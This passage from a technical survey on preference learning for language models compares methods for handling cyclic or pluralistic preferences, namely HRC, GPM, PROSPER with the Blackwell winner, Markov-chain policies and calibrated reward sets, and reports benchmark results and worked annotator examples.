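HRC with one plane scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2, 1.23 points above the best GPM. The gains in policy training shrank when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Gemma-2B as the preference model. HRC with DSPPO scored 41.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% for Bradley–Terry and 41.1% for GPM.

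### How much of the gain comes from cycles?

Probably little of HRC's gain on RewardBench 2 comes from representing cycles. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model scores correct responses above incorrect ones, which a single reward can do perfectly, so representing a cycle gives no direct advantage. HRC's lead on the Ties section, which the paper treats as evidence that it handles complex preferences, is only one prompt over the best baseline for each base model. Some design choices also change the score by about as much as the overall gain. Removing the limit on vector length raised the score of one Llama version from 70.7% to 71.3%, above every complete HRC model.

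The vector part does more than circulate. It would only circulate if the vectors averaged to zero, but in the trained Gemma-2B model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and the paper acknowledges that they may therefore carry some ranking information. The reversed schedule (λ = −1) also supports this, because the AlpacaEval score rose from 33.1% to 38.7% even though training began with the vector part alone and gave it most of the weight throughout. A purely circulating signal should not improve general quality that much, although the reward part did have some weight in the later rounds.

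The result from the default schedule supports the same conclusion, since it produced the best policy while giving the vector part less than half of its normal weight. HRC's advantage could come from having more parameters, from a better-behaved reward, or from the doubled ranking signal, which acts like a weaker KL penalty.

A developer could test whether the cycles are responsible for HRC's gains by computing its predicted preferences among the sampled responses, keeping only their ranking part, and repeating the training. If the policy does just as well, the cycles were not responsible. Until someone finds a clear difference on prompts with confirmed human cycles, GPM and HRC are best seen as ways to supply pairwise preferences to self-play with little compute. A developer still needs a rule, such as the maximal lottery, to turn those preferences into a policy.

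### Several criteria and the Blackwell winner

When a cycle arises because a verdict mixes several criteria, the developer can keep the criteria separate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI judge in *Back to Blackwell*. They gave Qwen3-14B a checklist for each of 100 prompts and had it compare several responses, either with one verdict on the whole checklist or with a separate verdict on each item. Separate verdicts produced fewer cycles and more often produced a Condorcet winner. Cycles and missing winners still occurred, though, and both became more common as the number of responses grew. A noisy judge would show the same increase even if its underlying preferences were transitive.

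Judging each criterion separately creates a new problem, because a policy can win on one criterion and lose on another. Kush Bhatia and colleagues proposed the Blackwell winner in 2020. It is the policy whose worst result across all opponents and criteria is as good as possible. With a single criterion, it is the maximal lottery.

Suppose everyone finds response X clearer and response Y more accurate. A policy that always gives X never wins on accuracy against an opponent that gives Y. An even mixture of X and Y wins at least 25% of the time on either criterion, and no policy can guarantee more. But if the opponent and the criterion were fixed first, the policy could copy the opponent and get 50%. The convergence proofs for self-play rely on the order of commitment not mattering. This is true with one criterion but not with several, so the proofs no longer apply.

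Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, PROSPER, avoids training an opponent by adding a KL penalty that keeps the opponent close to the reference policy. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the current policy and from the reference policy, and compare them on every criterion.
2. For each criterion, give more weight to the reference responses that do best against the current policy. The penalty makes the exact weights easy to calculate.
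3. For each prompt, choose the criterion on which the policy does worst against these weighted responses.
4. Raise the probability of responses that do well on that criterion against the same weighted responses.

The PROSPER paper trains Qwen2.5-7B on prompts with checklists and compares PROSPER with two simplified versions. The external baseline, RLCF, scores each response on every checklist item and combines the scores using weights written by another language model.

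| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 25.3% |
| RLCF | 42.5% | 17.2% |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2% | 38.2% |
| PROSPER with the reference policy as a fixed opponent | 47.6% | 33.6% |
| PROSPER | 49.2% | 37.6% |

The RLCF row comes from a reimplementation, and the checkpoint that RLCF's developers released did much better on AlpacaEval, at 28.1%. The comparison with a fixed opponent is the most relevant to cycles, because a fixed opponent and criterion give each response a single reward. Choosing the opponent adversarially added 1.6 and 4.0 points on the two benchmarks, and about one point on each for a 3-billion-parameter model. In these experiments, the adversary could choose between only two reference responses per prompt.

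Using PROSPER to guide one policy requires a carefully chosen list of criteria, because the criterion on which the policy does worst determines the result for each prompt. A trivial criterion therefore counts as much as an important one. The same is true if the criteria are groups of people. If each of the four rankings held by the 100 annotators were a criterion, the Blackwell winner would give A, B and C equal probability, however many people held each ranking.

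### Moving from one response to a better one

Koriyama and Liang build a policy from a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Here the state is a response. From response x, the chain moves to y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · e^(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. Repeating the step leads to a stable distribution over responses, which becomes the policy. If the preferences have no circulating part, this policy is the same as the one from ordinary reward training, and so is the penalised equilibrium of the preference game.

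When the cyclic part is small, the theory also predicts that the first step of either method, starting from the reference policy, closely matches training on a reward equal to each response's average score. The cyclic part first affects training at the second step, and later steps add little. One round against a fixed opponent therefore cannot fully use a better preference model, because the cyclic part averages out against that opponent.

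The next table shows the three approaches applied to the 100 annotators. Preference strength is the log-odds divided by τ, and the reference policy gives each response equal probability.

| Method | τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds as a reward | 1 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Preference game | 1 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Markov chain | 1 | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Average log-odds as a reward | 0.1 | 92% | 2% | 5% |
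| Preference game | 0.1 | 38% | 12% | 50% |
| Markov chain | 0.1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |

At τ = 1 the methods nearly agree. At τ = 0.1, the chain almost always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends about a third of its time on each, almost regardless of the sizes of the majorities. A policy that always gives A would beat this mix 55% of the time. At τ = 1, each step is also guaranteed to reduce the distance to the final distribution by about half, but at τ = 0.1 the guaranteed reduction is below 0.01%.

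The chain is useful in practice because a user who dislikes an answer could ask for another step and get one that people tend to prefer. This would require a language model that can sample a replacement for a given response with the right probabilities. The numerical test used a simulated set of 20 responses, so the method still needs to be tested on open-ended text. It also needs an argument for preferring its stable distribution when optimisation is strong.

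### Several rewards instead of one

If each person's preferences are consistent but their combined preferences form a cycle, giving each group its own reward removes the cycle. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes learning a weighted set of rewards such that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of rewards that favour one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the 100 annotators, four rewards, one for each ranking, meet this standard with weights of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%.

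A set of rewards can represent only cycles that consistent rankings could produce, so the vote shares around a cycle of three can total at most 2. The simulated cycle in *COMAL* has a total of 2.6, so no set of rewards could represent it, though GPM could. Several sets may also fit the votes equally well, because the second group of 100 annotators has different rankings from the first but the same vote shares.

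Describing the preferences of AI judges may also take several orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports repeated choices by seven open models among jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. It tests whether a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, at least as often as the larger of those two majorities. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, which rules out a single ordering with independent noise. Holding the wording and order of the question constant did not remove the effect.

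The study then fits a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each choice, the mixture picks one ordering at random and either follows it or, with some probability, flips a coin. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, and it improved most on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas also split into groups. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored protecting law-abiding, high-status people.

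The number of orderings is less certain. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five, and several fits came close to five. Noise that affects related items together can also look like an extra ordering.

Not every ordering represents a point of view worth preserving. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. These are mistakes, and reproducing them in proportion to their weights would make a policy worse. A developer therefore has to decide which orderings reflect legitimate disagreement before giving them any influence.

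Even with a perfect set of rewards, the policy depends on how they are combined. For the 100 annotators, averaging the four rewards with equal gaps between ranks gives the Borda count, which selects A. Drawing one reward at random for each answer amounts to random dictatorship, and holding a vote across the rewards on each pair leads to the maximal lottery.
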